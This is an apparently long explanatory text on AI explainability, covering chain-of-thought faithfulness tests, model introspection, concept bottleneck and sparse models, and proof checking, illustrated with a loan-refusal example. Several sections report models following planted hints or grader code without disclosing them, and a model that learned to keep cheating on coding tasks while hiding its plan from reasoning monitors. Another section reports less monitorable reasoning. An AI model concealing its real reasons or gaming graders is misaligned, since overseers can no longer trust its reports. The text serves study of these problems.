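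The remaining reason, the state of the products, is weak evidence about the method. VERSES said in 2024 that Genius was suited to cybersecurity, fraud detection and financial forecasting. If Genius had clearly outperformed deep learning at such work, VERSES would probably have found investors or customers more easily. The company's difficulties are consistent with the published tests, in which active inference did best on tasks that people could describe accurately beforehand. But poor management of a good product could also explain them, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

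VERSES ran all of these comparisons, and the closure left the team that knew AXIOM best without the company's support to test it on harder problems. The code for AXIOM and its ten games is still public, so another group could try games that violate AXIOM's assumptions or test whether people can predict its moves.

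## Whether a system's own explanation can be believed

The lender's network refuses an applicant who missed a payment and has no debt, although it would lend to her if she owed 40% of her income. Suppose the lender gives a language model only her application and the decision, and asks it to write her refusal letter. The model might write that she has too little experience of borrowing, even though the network has no input for experience and would also refuse someone who had repaid loans for twenty years, missed one payment and now owed nothing. The explanation sounds sensible, and a loan officer would probably approve it.

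The letter is a report, written after the decision. The record is the log of the calculation itself, which contains 1 for the missed payment, 0 for the debt, 1.50 for A, 0 for B and a score of 0.40. It is faithful as long as the logging works, but the applicant would not understand it. MYCIN avoided this problem by using English templates. Most systems that explain themselves in words, including some with explicit models, produce reports.

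### An agent that explains its moves

Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, simulated an active inference agent that answers questions about its own behaviour. The agent starts in a maze like the earlier one, where a cue shows which side the reward is on. After two moves, it is asked to explain one of them. It replies by filling a few gaps in a fixed sentence pattern, such as whether it knew where the reward was and what it did.

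The agent's model has two levels. The fast level handles individual moves and words. The slow level tracks the order of events (maze, question, answer) and stores a summary of the maze run, which contains the two moves and the reward's position. The agent gets no useful observations from the maze while it listens or speaks, so its answer depends on this summary.

In the simulation, the agent went to the cue, saw that the reward was on the right, and went there. When asked about the first move, it answered that it had not known where the reward was, so it had gone to the cue to explore. When asked about the second move, it answered that it had known where the reward was and had gone right to find it. Both answers match the beliefs the program logged during the run.

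Even these correct answers are less informative than the record. "Explored" suggests curiosity, but the earlier maze calculation showed that an agent can choose the cue purely for the reward. An auditor would need the plans' scores to tell whether the agent chose it out of curiosity or for the reward.

Parr and Pezzulo then questioned the agent without first running it through the maze. It had made no moves to explain, but it had two chances to answer. Its first answer was that it had not known where the reward was, that the reward was on the left, and that it had gone straight there. This is incoherent under the agent's own model, in which going straight to the reward is a sign of having known where it was. Its second answer, that it had guessed where the reward was and guessed wrong, was consistent but described events that never happened.

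### Where the invented story came from

The agent infers its reasons rather than looking them up. It works out which reasons would best account for what it remembers, just as it infers the reward's position from the cue, and then produces the most probable words. After a real run, the summary leaves only one plausible explanation. When there has been no run, the agent still has to choose among many about equally plausible explanations, because its vocabulary doesn't include "I don't know".

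The agent then hears its own answer and treats it as evidence. For example, an agent might give even odds to left and right, say "left" more or less at random, and assume that the words it hears are correct nine times out of ten. Hearing "left" once raises its belief in "left" to 90%, and hearing it again raises it to almost 99%, although the agent has learned nothing about the maze. In the simulation, the slow level made the rest of the story fit what the agent had already said. The same thing happened on a smaller scale after a real run, when hearing itself say that the reward was on the right made the agent more confident that it was.

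Parr and Pezzulo conclude that understanding one's own actions is "constrained confabulation". In neurology, confabulations are invented memories that patients sincerely believe. On this view, every explanation of one's own behaviour is a guess that is accurate only when good evidence constrains it.

The researchers removed the maze run and gave the agent no way to admit ignorance, so a critic could say they forced this result. They agree that an "I don't know" option might prevent some false explanations, but they doubt it would be easy to add, since the agent would have to infer what it doesn't know, which people are also bad at. The simulation still shows that an explicit model does not guarantee a faithful report, because every state in the model had a name and the agent produced its false story by applying the model as designed. The explicit model does let researchers catch the error,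 since they can see from the agent's logged beliefs that it was uncertain about its moves when questioned.

Memory can also fail in subtler ways. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026), in *The active construction of past episodes*, used a similar agent to study human memory disorders. It simulates a walker at a fork, where one path leads home, the other is flooded, and a signpost further back shows which is which. A healthy walker goes back to the signpost, takes the right-hand path, and can explain why. The researchers then weakened one part of its memory at a time:

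| What they weakened | What happened |
|---|---|
| Storing the walk | The walker was unsure which way home was until it heard itself say "right", which happened to be correct |
| Turning the memory into words | It explained its second move when the question was about its first |
| Keeping the memory over time | It forgot the question and said it hadn't known the way, so it had checked by going right |
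| Ignoring the current view while remembering | It misremembered the route, but could still mostly put the right words together |

The answer about the wrong move is the hardest of these faults to notice. It is fluent and accurately describes something the walker did, so a reader would see the mistake only by comparing it with the question and the record.

### Putting an agent's beliefs into words

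Albarracin and colleagues propose designing agents to report on themselves, using a model with three levels. The lowest level chooses actions. The middle level takes the lowest level's conclusions as data and controls what the agent attends to, and the top level tracks that attention. A language model, or something similar, then turns the agent's beliefs and reasoning into ordinary sentences. Albarracin and colleagues describe this last step as relatively straightforward and point to a simulated agent from 2019 that could report its emotional states, but they did not build or test the full design.

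The upper levels would have better evidence than the agent that never entered the maze, because they receive the lower level's beliefs while it is deciding. They would still be making inferences, and could use only what the lower level passed up. If the lower level of a lending agent stopped scoring a plan early and didn't pass this on, the agent's report could not mention it.

The translator is a more serious weakness because it is a large language model, which Albarracin and colleagues themselves class as a black box. Suppose a lending agent passes it a 47% risk of default, a limit of 25% and the two facts the agent used. A language model trained on thousands of refusal letters might add "unstable employment" because such letters often mention it, even though the agent has no state for employment. The letter would then give a reason that played no part in the decision, although the lender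 could still read the agent's own model.

Engineers could test the translator by changing the agent's beliefs and checking how the letter changes. If they change the agent's beliefs so that debt no longer counts against the applicant, the letter should stop giving debt as a reason. If they change something the agent doesn't use, such as the applicant's name, the reasons should stay the same. They could also show people only the letters, ask them to work out what the agent believed, and compare the answers with the log. A few hundred cases would give an error rate for the translator, even if no one understood how it works.

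A lender with a dozen possible reasons for refusing a loan may not need a language model to explain its decisions. Fixed templates like MYCIN's produce stiff prose, but they cannot add a reason the program didn't use.

### Whether language models mention the hints they use

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often treat this text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that a quarter of the papers it surveyed presented written reasoning as a way to interpret the model, as did 38% of the papers on medical AI (16 of 42).

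As a model writes out its reasoning, the text becomes part of its input, so it can affect the answer. But the text may not mention everything that happened inside the network as the model produced each word.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

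*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 openly available models. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their explanations acknowledged using the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to size. It was 79.4% for hints that supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for hints claiming that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. If loan files contain earlier decisions, a model might therefore repeat an old refusal and give other reasons for it.

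The absolute figures are much less certain. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence far more often than a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, which did so only 7% of the time. But estimates for DeepSeek-R1 itself vary widely:

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Hints admitted |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
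| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with one language model as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with a keyword search and three judges for unclear cases | 94.8% |

Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, and the model may have changed between the tests. But the last two rows come from the same answers, so the 20-point gap between them is entirely due to the method of judging.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on* describes tests that an automated research program at Redwood Research ran on 30 models, mostly following human designs. One transcript shows why judges disagree. DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin and understands that she will die without it. The prompt includes code, supposedly from a hidden grader, that accepts only option B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. In its reasoning, the model mentions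 the code several times but keeps returning to option C, offering insulin and letting her refuse, and ends with C. It then answers B, citing her lack of family and the seriousness of the decision but not the code. One judge, Claude Opus 4.8, called this faithful because the model mentions the code in its reasoning and its answer follows the code. Another, Claude 3 Opus, called it unfaithful because the model argues in its reasoning against relying on the code.

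A refused applicant would see only the final answer, where omissions are most common. Young used a rough keyword search and found that about 87.5% of the private reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Most of these tests use hints that point to wrong answers, which probably makes models look more open than they are in ordinary use. All 30 models in the Redwood tests were more likely to admit following a wrong hint than a right one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some models given a right hint may have solved the problem themselves on a second attempt, but a gap of 19 points remained when the tests excluded questions that the model sometimes got right unaided. A shortcut that usually works, such as judging applicants by postcode, may be the kind that a model leaves out of its explanation.

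In the same tests, the newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. That result is hard to interpret because OpenAI releases only summaries of the models' reasoning, and a summary may omit a hint that the full text mentions.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. A model might say yes when asked if one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give different reasons each time. Models trained to reason did better but were still not entirely faithful.

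### Asking a model about its inner workings

A different approach is to ask the model how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose workings they could partly trace with attribution graphs. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total and, in parallel, worked out that the last digit had to be 5. But when they asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to do sums and to explain them separately, so its explanation accurately described how people add but not how it had reached its own answer.

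In October 2025 Lindsey published experiments that tested whether models can ever report their internal states correctly. Because a model's true state is hard to know, he created one. He recorded the pattern that a concept produces in a model's units, added that pattern to the units during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the thought and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been injected, so the successes were not lucky guesses.

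In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier processing, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model's answers draw on something like a memory of its earlier state, and that a false memory can make those answers wrong.

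Ely Hahami and colleagues later found a similar 20% success rate in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its performance collapsed when they asked about the injected concept in other ways, such as by multiple choice. However, it could identify which of four strengths the injection had up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Models therefore seem to have some access to their own states, but it is too inconsistent for anyone to rely on a model's explanation of a particular decision.

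### How training can hide the reasons

Developers train reasoning models partly by having other programs grade their work. If those programs also receive the written reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that earns higher grades. OpenAI researchers showed in March 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning the plan. Some developers therefore grade only the final result.

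That removes the direct pressure to hide things, but other parts of training may still affect what a model writes. In September 2026 OpenAI said the reasoning of its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning people can learn less about the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

### When written reasoning is good evidence

Some researchers think the hint tests are too strict. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since no short text can describe everything a network does. They found that models mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings, when they had room to write more. They also found that a hint the model never mentions can still change its written reasoning, which then changes the answer. *Unfaithful chain of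 thought as nudged reasoning* similarly suggests that models may leave a hint out because mentioning it doesn't help them reach an answer.

The distinction is fair, but it does little to help the refused applicant. Suppose her postcode leads a model to focus on the weak points in her finances. Every reason it writes down may then have contributed to the refusal, but if the postcode changed the outcome, an explanation that omits it is not faithful. She needs to know about the postcode to challenge discrimination.

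The better argument for trusting a model's written reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares this reasoning to a scratchpad. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in its reasoning. If using a hint takes several steps, the model has to write them down, and a reader can find them.

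METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether models' written reasoning can be believed, using mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided. It gave them clues of varying difficulty, including an email exchange in which the answer was the solution to a brainteaser plus 4. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model might have hidden both the steps and its use of the clue.

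This result is based on a looser definition of faithfulness than the hint tests use. A model could claim to have seen the numbers in a dream and still pass, provided it wrote out the calculation. Under the stricter definition, models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues consistently, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. But Dhoot's *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires* reports a similar pattern in 11 models, which often hid their use of simple hints but seldom hid their use of hints that required computation.

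METR also built a detector, a language model that read the reasoning and judged whether a run had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had and cleared 96.2% of those that hadn't. Even for the easiest clues, which models often failed to mention, it caught about 99%. This would make it a good first filter, but a poor basis for accusations when misuse is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, it would flag about 475 runs in every 10,000, and only 99 of those would be real cases.

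Refusing a loan because of a missed payment and a debt ratio is easy for a language model, so it could decide in a single step and then write reasons that played no part in the decision. For simple decisions like this, the lender would learn more by changing one fact in the application and running the model again several times than by reading the model's reasons.

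## Neural networks built to be readable or checked by symbolic tools

A lender that can't trust a language model's explanation for refusing a loan can change the application and run the model again, but this tests only one possible reason at a time. Some researchers try to avoid the problem by building the system differently. They can train a network whose internal numbers have meanings from the start, or have a network write a readable program that makes the decisions. They can also leave the network opaque and use a separate program to check its results.

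### Named concepts between input and decision

Concept bottleneck models make errors such as a misread payslip easier to trace and correct, by splitting the work into two steps:

scanned documents → named concepts → decision

A network reads the documents and gives each concept, such as "missed payment" or "unstable income", a number from 0 to 1. The decision depends only on these numbers. If a clerk sees 0.95 for "missed payment" but finds that the bank statement belongs to someone else, the clerk can set the number to 0, and the system recalculates the decision. The correction works even if nobody knows how the network reads bank statements.

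In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) used a network to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. The network predicted features that radiologists look for, such as a narrowed joint, and based the grade on them. Correcting two of the predicted features reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so corrections from a doctor who sometimes makes mistakes would reduce the error less.

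Koh and colleagues also found that equally accurate models could respond differently to corrections. Models with a linear last step, the easiest kind to read, improved less when corrected than models with a nonlinear one. A buyer who wants a correctable system therefore has to test how it responds to corrections.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for these models, distinguishes correcting a concept from editing the input. The clerk in the example corrected a concept. Replacing the wrong bank statement would have edited the input, and would also have fixed anything else the network had derived from that statement.

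The concepts can also be written as text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a classifier identifies an image from a caption. For the flower species it most often misclassified, adding one correct concept to the caption raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8%. The experimenters chose that concept by looking up the right answer, so the result is good evidence that the caption affects the decision but little evidence of whether a user would know what to add.

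Even when a model's concepts are readable, the step that turns them into a prediction can be opaque. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) note that designers often leave this step as a black box or simplify it and lose accuracy. They train a readable model made of decision trees to imitate the step, and use it to suggest which concepts a user with little time should check first. If the original step still makes the decisions, Rudin's warning about imitations applies.

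### When a concept carries hidden information

A concept's name is misleading if its number also carries other information. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a score above zero, and the last step is:

score = 3 × missed payment + 2 × unstable income − 3.3

Two applicants with steady incomes have each missed a payment. For "unstable income", the network gives the first 0.1 and the second 0.3. Both numbers mean "probably not", but the applicants' scores are −0.1 and 0.3, so the lender refuses only the second. If the network gives 0.3 to people from one district and 0.1 to everyone else, the real reason for the refusal is where the applicant lives.

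Researchers call this leakage, and it can develop when engineers train both steps together. If the district helps predict defaults but isn't one of the concepts, the model's error falls when information about the district gets into a number that the last step uses.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would give both applicants a score of −0.3, so both would get a loan. But rounding discards uncertainty, because 0.55 and 0.99 both become 1. Alternatively, engineers can train the last step on the true values of the concepts, so it doesn't learn to rely on hidden differences.

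Leakage is hard to notice because the formula still works. If an auditor lowers the number for "unstable income", the score falls by exactly the predicted amount. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the effect of a number and the accuracy of its label as separate questions, and gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. An auditor could check the loan system for leakage by comparing applicants with equally steady incomes to see whether the number still varies by district.

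### Networks with few connections

Concept bottlenecks need people or programs to label the concepts in advance. Another approach lets the network develop its own concepts but removes most of its connections, which makes it harder for a unit to be used for many unrelated tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

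The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for a small circuit, meaning a set of units and connections that can still do the task when every other unit is fixed at its average value. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (units or channels that carry information) and nine connections. Early in the network, one unit detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Later, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit includes this attention step, which attribution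 graphs leave unexplained.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. Two opening brackets in 20 pieces of text give an average of 0.10, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. In 40 pieces, the same two brackets give an average of 0.05, so the model writes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability made it.

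The circuit predicted a fault that nobody had seen, which is strong evidence that it is right. But the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. They could describe the main steps in tracking a variable's type, but not a circuit in which every part had one meaning.

Other circuits may be less reliable. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It also tested the circuit-finding method on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for an ordinary pronoun task, that was right more than 95% of the time, even though there was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense task.

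The replication also used sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can get the pronoun right by matching the first person's gender or by using the opposite of the second person's. The full model must have used the first name, because it still got 81% of sentences right when both people had the same gender. But the search often found a circuit that failed on those sentences. The replication set unused units to zero instead of their average values, which may have made this problem worse. The replication concludes that the search method is flawed, but does not reject sparse training.

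Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set the weight to zero, note where the model's predictions change, and have a language model describe those places in a short piece of code. To pass, the description must account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect on new text while applying to no more than half of that text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes the test.

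Researchers can also limit how many units are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 units in each layer's main processing block can be active at a time. They had a language model describe each of 100 units and then use the description to predict when the unit would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 61% for units in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

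In one example, 11 units were enough to make the model complete "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". Without them, the probability of "eat" fell to about a fifth of its original value, which suggests that they account for most of the prediction but not all of it.

Both approaches make the network less efficient. The story model's processing blocks are eight times as wide as those of the ordinary model it matches. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they do not expect to train a leading model this way. Barez and colleagues report that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, whereas leading language models have many billions.

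### A larger model with 33,000 named concepts

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs announced an 8-billion-parameter language model that applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to general text (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). To get the concept labels, the company's researchers had language models tag millions of documents, grouped the tags into about 33,700 concepts, and trained another model to label the rest of the training text.

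Just before Steerling-8B chooses a word, it represents its internal state as a sum of three parts, which are named concepts, unnamed concepts, and a remainder. The score of each possible word is then an exact sum as well:

word score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

For example, "refuse" might get a score of 5.0, with 2.0 from "loan default", 0.8 from "household debt", 1.9 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. If an operator removes "loan default", the score falls to exactly 3.0. *Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes using this kind of edit to steer the model away from giving instructions for explosives.

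The sum explains only the last step. Most of the calculation happens earlier, in an ordinary deep network that works out from the text how active "loan default" should be. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The model can also identify the input words that affected an answer and passages in the training data that resemble it, though the resemblance does not show that those passages caused the answer.

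A forum post about Steerling-8B objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. This is wrong at the last step, where the named concepts are part of the sum that sets each word's score. But the objection does raise the questions of whether the names are accurate and how much of each score comes from unnamed concepts.

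Madsen and colleagues tested the names by showing people words typical of the texts labelled with a concept. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. Other ratings compared different names for the same words, covering 34 of the concepts. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names borrowed from related concepts below 3. These results suggest that the names describe the texts well, but they do not rule out leakage, because the numbers inside Steerling-8B could still carry information that the names don't describe.

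The cost is much lower than for weight-sparse models. Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept step, and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with size. Guide Labs published these averages over seven tests in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026):

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
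| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B beats two models trained with comparable amounts of computing, which partly supports Guide Labs' claim that it beats such models. But LLaDA used about as much computing as those two and scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B. The models also differ in their training data, so the company's comparison of its own models with and without concepts is better evidence of how much adding concepts reduces performance. All the models in the table are far weaker than the leading commercial models of 2026.

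### Programs written by a language model

A network can also write a readable program that then makes the decision without the network. Imbue's method for the ARC puzzles does this, writing a new program for each puzzle, unlike the combination of AlexNot with a neural solver.

In October 2025 Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach for board and card games, in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They gave a language model the rules of a game in English and some records of play. The model wrote Python code for the legal moves, the effect of each move and the score. The system tested this code against the records and sent any errors back to the model to correct. A conventional search program then used the code to look ahead and choose moves.

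They tested the system on ten games, four of which they had invented. In nine of the ten, it did at least as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. The code does the same job as table B in the maze, and anyone can compare it with the rulebook. If the code allows an illegal move, a programmer can find and correct the line responsible. The choice of a particular move is harder to follow because, as in AXIOM, it depends on many simulated continuations.

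Games suit this method because people have already written down short, complete rules for them. Lending has no such rules, and the length of a lending program also depends on how the facts about an applicant combine. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways. If each fact adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, 20 numbers cover every combination, but if the effect of each fact depends on all the others, the program may need a separate instruction for each combination. Code stays short when the parts of a problem are fairly independent or when a few general rules cover most cases.

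A short program can also hide an opaque step. A lending program might contain the readable-looking line "if income_is_stable(payslip)", but if that function sends the payslip to a language model, the program depends on a judgement that nobody can trace. Replacing the function's name with a meaningless one, as McDermott advised, would reveal this.

Nor does readable code show why the language model chose a particular rule or number.

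### Answers with a proof

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check works just as well if the factors were a lucky guess, and it doesn't show how anyone found them.

Proof checkers apply the same idea to mathematics. Lean, one of the best known, is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its central program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results by fixed rules. A neural network can suggest steps by any method, because Lean rejects the invalid ones.

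Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a neural network to search for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check each step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth, for a combined score at the silver-medal level. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then spent up to three days on some of them, training on and searching through possible proofs.

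In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which contains solutions to ten open research problems. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, its model Astra found the arguments, people used Astra to turn them into manuscripts, and Astra then wrote each argument in Lean. Lean lets users mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reports that the ten proofs contain no such marks.

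Long proofs are hard to check by hand. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents earlier attempts at research problems, OpenAI noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Only some of the manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 have Lean proofs, so the others still depend on expert review.

Lean can confirm that a formal statement is true, but not that it means the same as the original question. If someone leaves out a condition while translating the problem, Lean may certify an easier theorem. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question, though that usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

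The proof shows why the theorem is true but not how the network found it. OpenAI also published the model's account of its thinking for each problem. That account has the same weaknesses as other written reasoning, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, needs to know what actually led to the decision.

### Why there is no proof for a loan or a diagnosis

To prove that a refusal is correct, the lender would need a formal definition of "correct". It could define a correct refusal as one where the calculated risk of default is above 25%, but not as one where the applicant would default, because no axiom or record can establish what she would do. A program could then check the arithmetic, but not whether past borrowers are a good guide to this applicant.

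Medicine has the same problem, because symptoms alone do not logically imply a diagnosis, even if a biopsy might later confirm it. Tests on past patients can show how often a system is right, which is useful evidence but does not prove that it will be right about the next patient.

A checking program can still verify some properties of a lending system. For example, the lender could reasonably require that more debt never turns a refusal into a loan. The lender's nine-number network breaks this rule for some applicants who have missed a payment. The program could find such a case, and the lender could insist on a network that passes the check. That network would not have this fault, but it could still make bad decisions in other ways.

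The three approaches therefore meet different requirements:

| Requirement | Network built to be readable | Program written by a network | Result with a checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable parts | partly, since many parts have no name and some names may be inaccurate | yes, if the code is short and doesn't call a network | yes for the statement and proof, no for the network |
| Traceable steps | for small circuits, or from concepts to decision | yes for short programs, rarely for long searches | a computer can follow every step, but a person may not have time |
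| Faithful explanation | good for some steps, missing for others | yes for the decision, no for how the network chose the code | shows why the result is true, not how the network found it |
| Stated uncertainty | only if the figures match later outcomes | only if the program calculates it and the figures match later outcomes | a proof settles the statement, but not whether the statement fits the real question |
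| Correctability | often, though side effects remain | yes, by editing the code | people can change what needs proving, but not predictably change how the network searches |

### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend proof checking to systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three main parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

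For example, a network might control the valve that fills a 100-litre tank. In the world model, at most 3 litres flow in each minute, and the specification requires that the tank never overflow. The controller checks the level every five minutes, so the water can rise by up to 15 litres between checks. If the network outputs a plan to close the valve whenever the level is above 85 litres, the verifier accepts it, because the level can never pass 85 + 15 = 100 litres. If the plan sets the limit at 90 litres, the verifier rejects it, because the level could reach 105 litres.

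People can trust this result without understanding the network, but they do have to trust the world model. If a storm raises the flow to 4 litres a minute, the tank can gain 20 litres between checks and overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Critics think this is the main weakness of the proposal. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world. For many of the risks people worry about, no model is accurate enough. For example, proving that a machine for making DNA will never produce something harmful would require a model of how any possible sequence affects the human body. Biologists don't have one, and measuring the state of a real body precisely enough would also be hard.

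Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. The tank's designer could assume a flow of up to 5 litres a minute. The water could then rise by 25 litres between checks, so the valve would have to close at 75 litres, and the proof would still hold in the storm. But the tank would often be less full than it could be. With a very cautious model of a complicated setting, the verifier might reject every useful plan.

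They also propose monitoring the system while it runs. If a sensor measures a flow above the assumed limit, a simple backup controller can shut the valve immediately. This helps when the system can detect the problem quickly and has a safe state to return to, such as a closed valve. It is harder to apply to an aircraft, which can't stop in the air.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as those already applied to critical infrastructure that poses comparable risks, and that developers should have to provide the evidence. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't show that a proof will be possible in every field where people want to use AI.

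Writing the specification is also difficult. "The tank must not overflow" is easy to express in mathematics, but "do not harm the patient" is not, because a treatment can cause pain now and prevent worse later. If the formal version leaves out a type of harm, the verifier will accept plans that cause it. People can find such omissions, or mistakes in the world model, only if they can read the specification and the model. A model that covers a hospital or an economy could be too long for anyone to read, even if every line is clear.

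The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. One proposed use was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers already have good mathematical models of grids and clear limits on safe operation, so the objections about modelling are weaker there than in medicine or lending.
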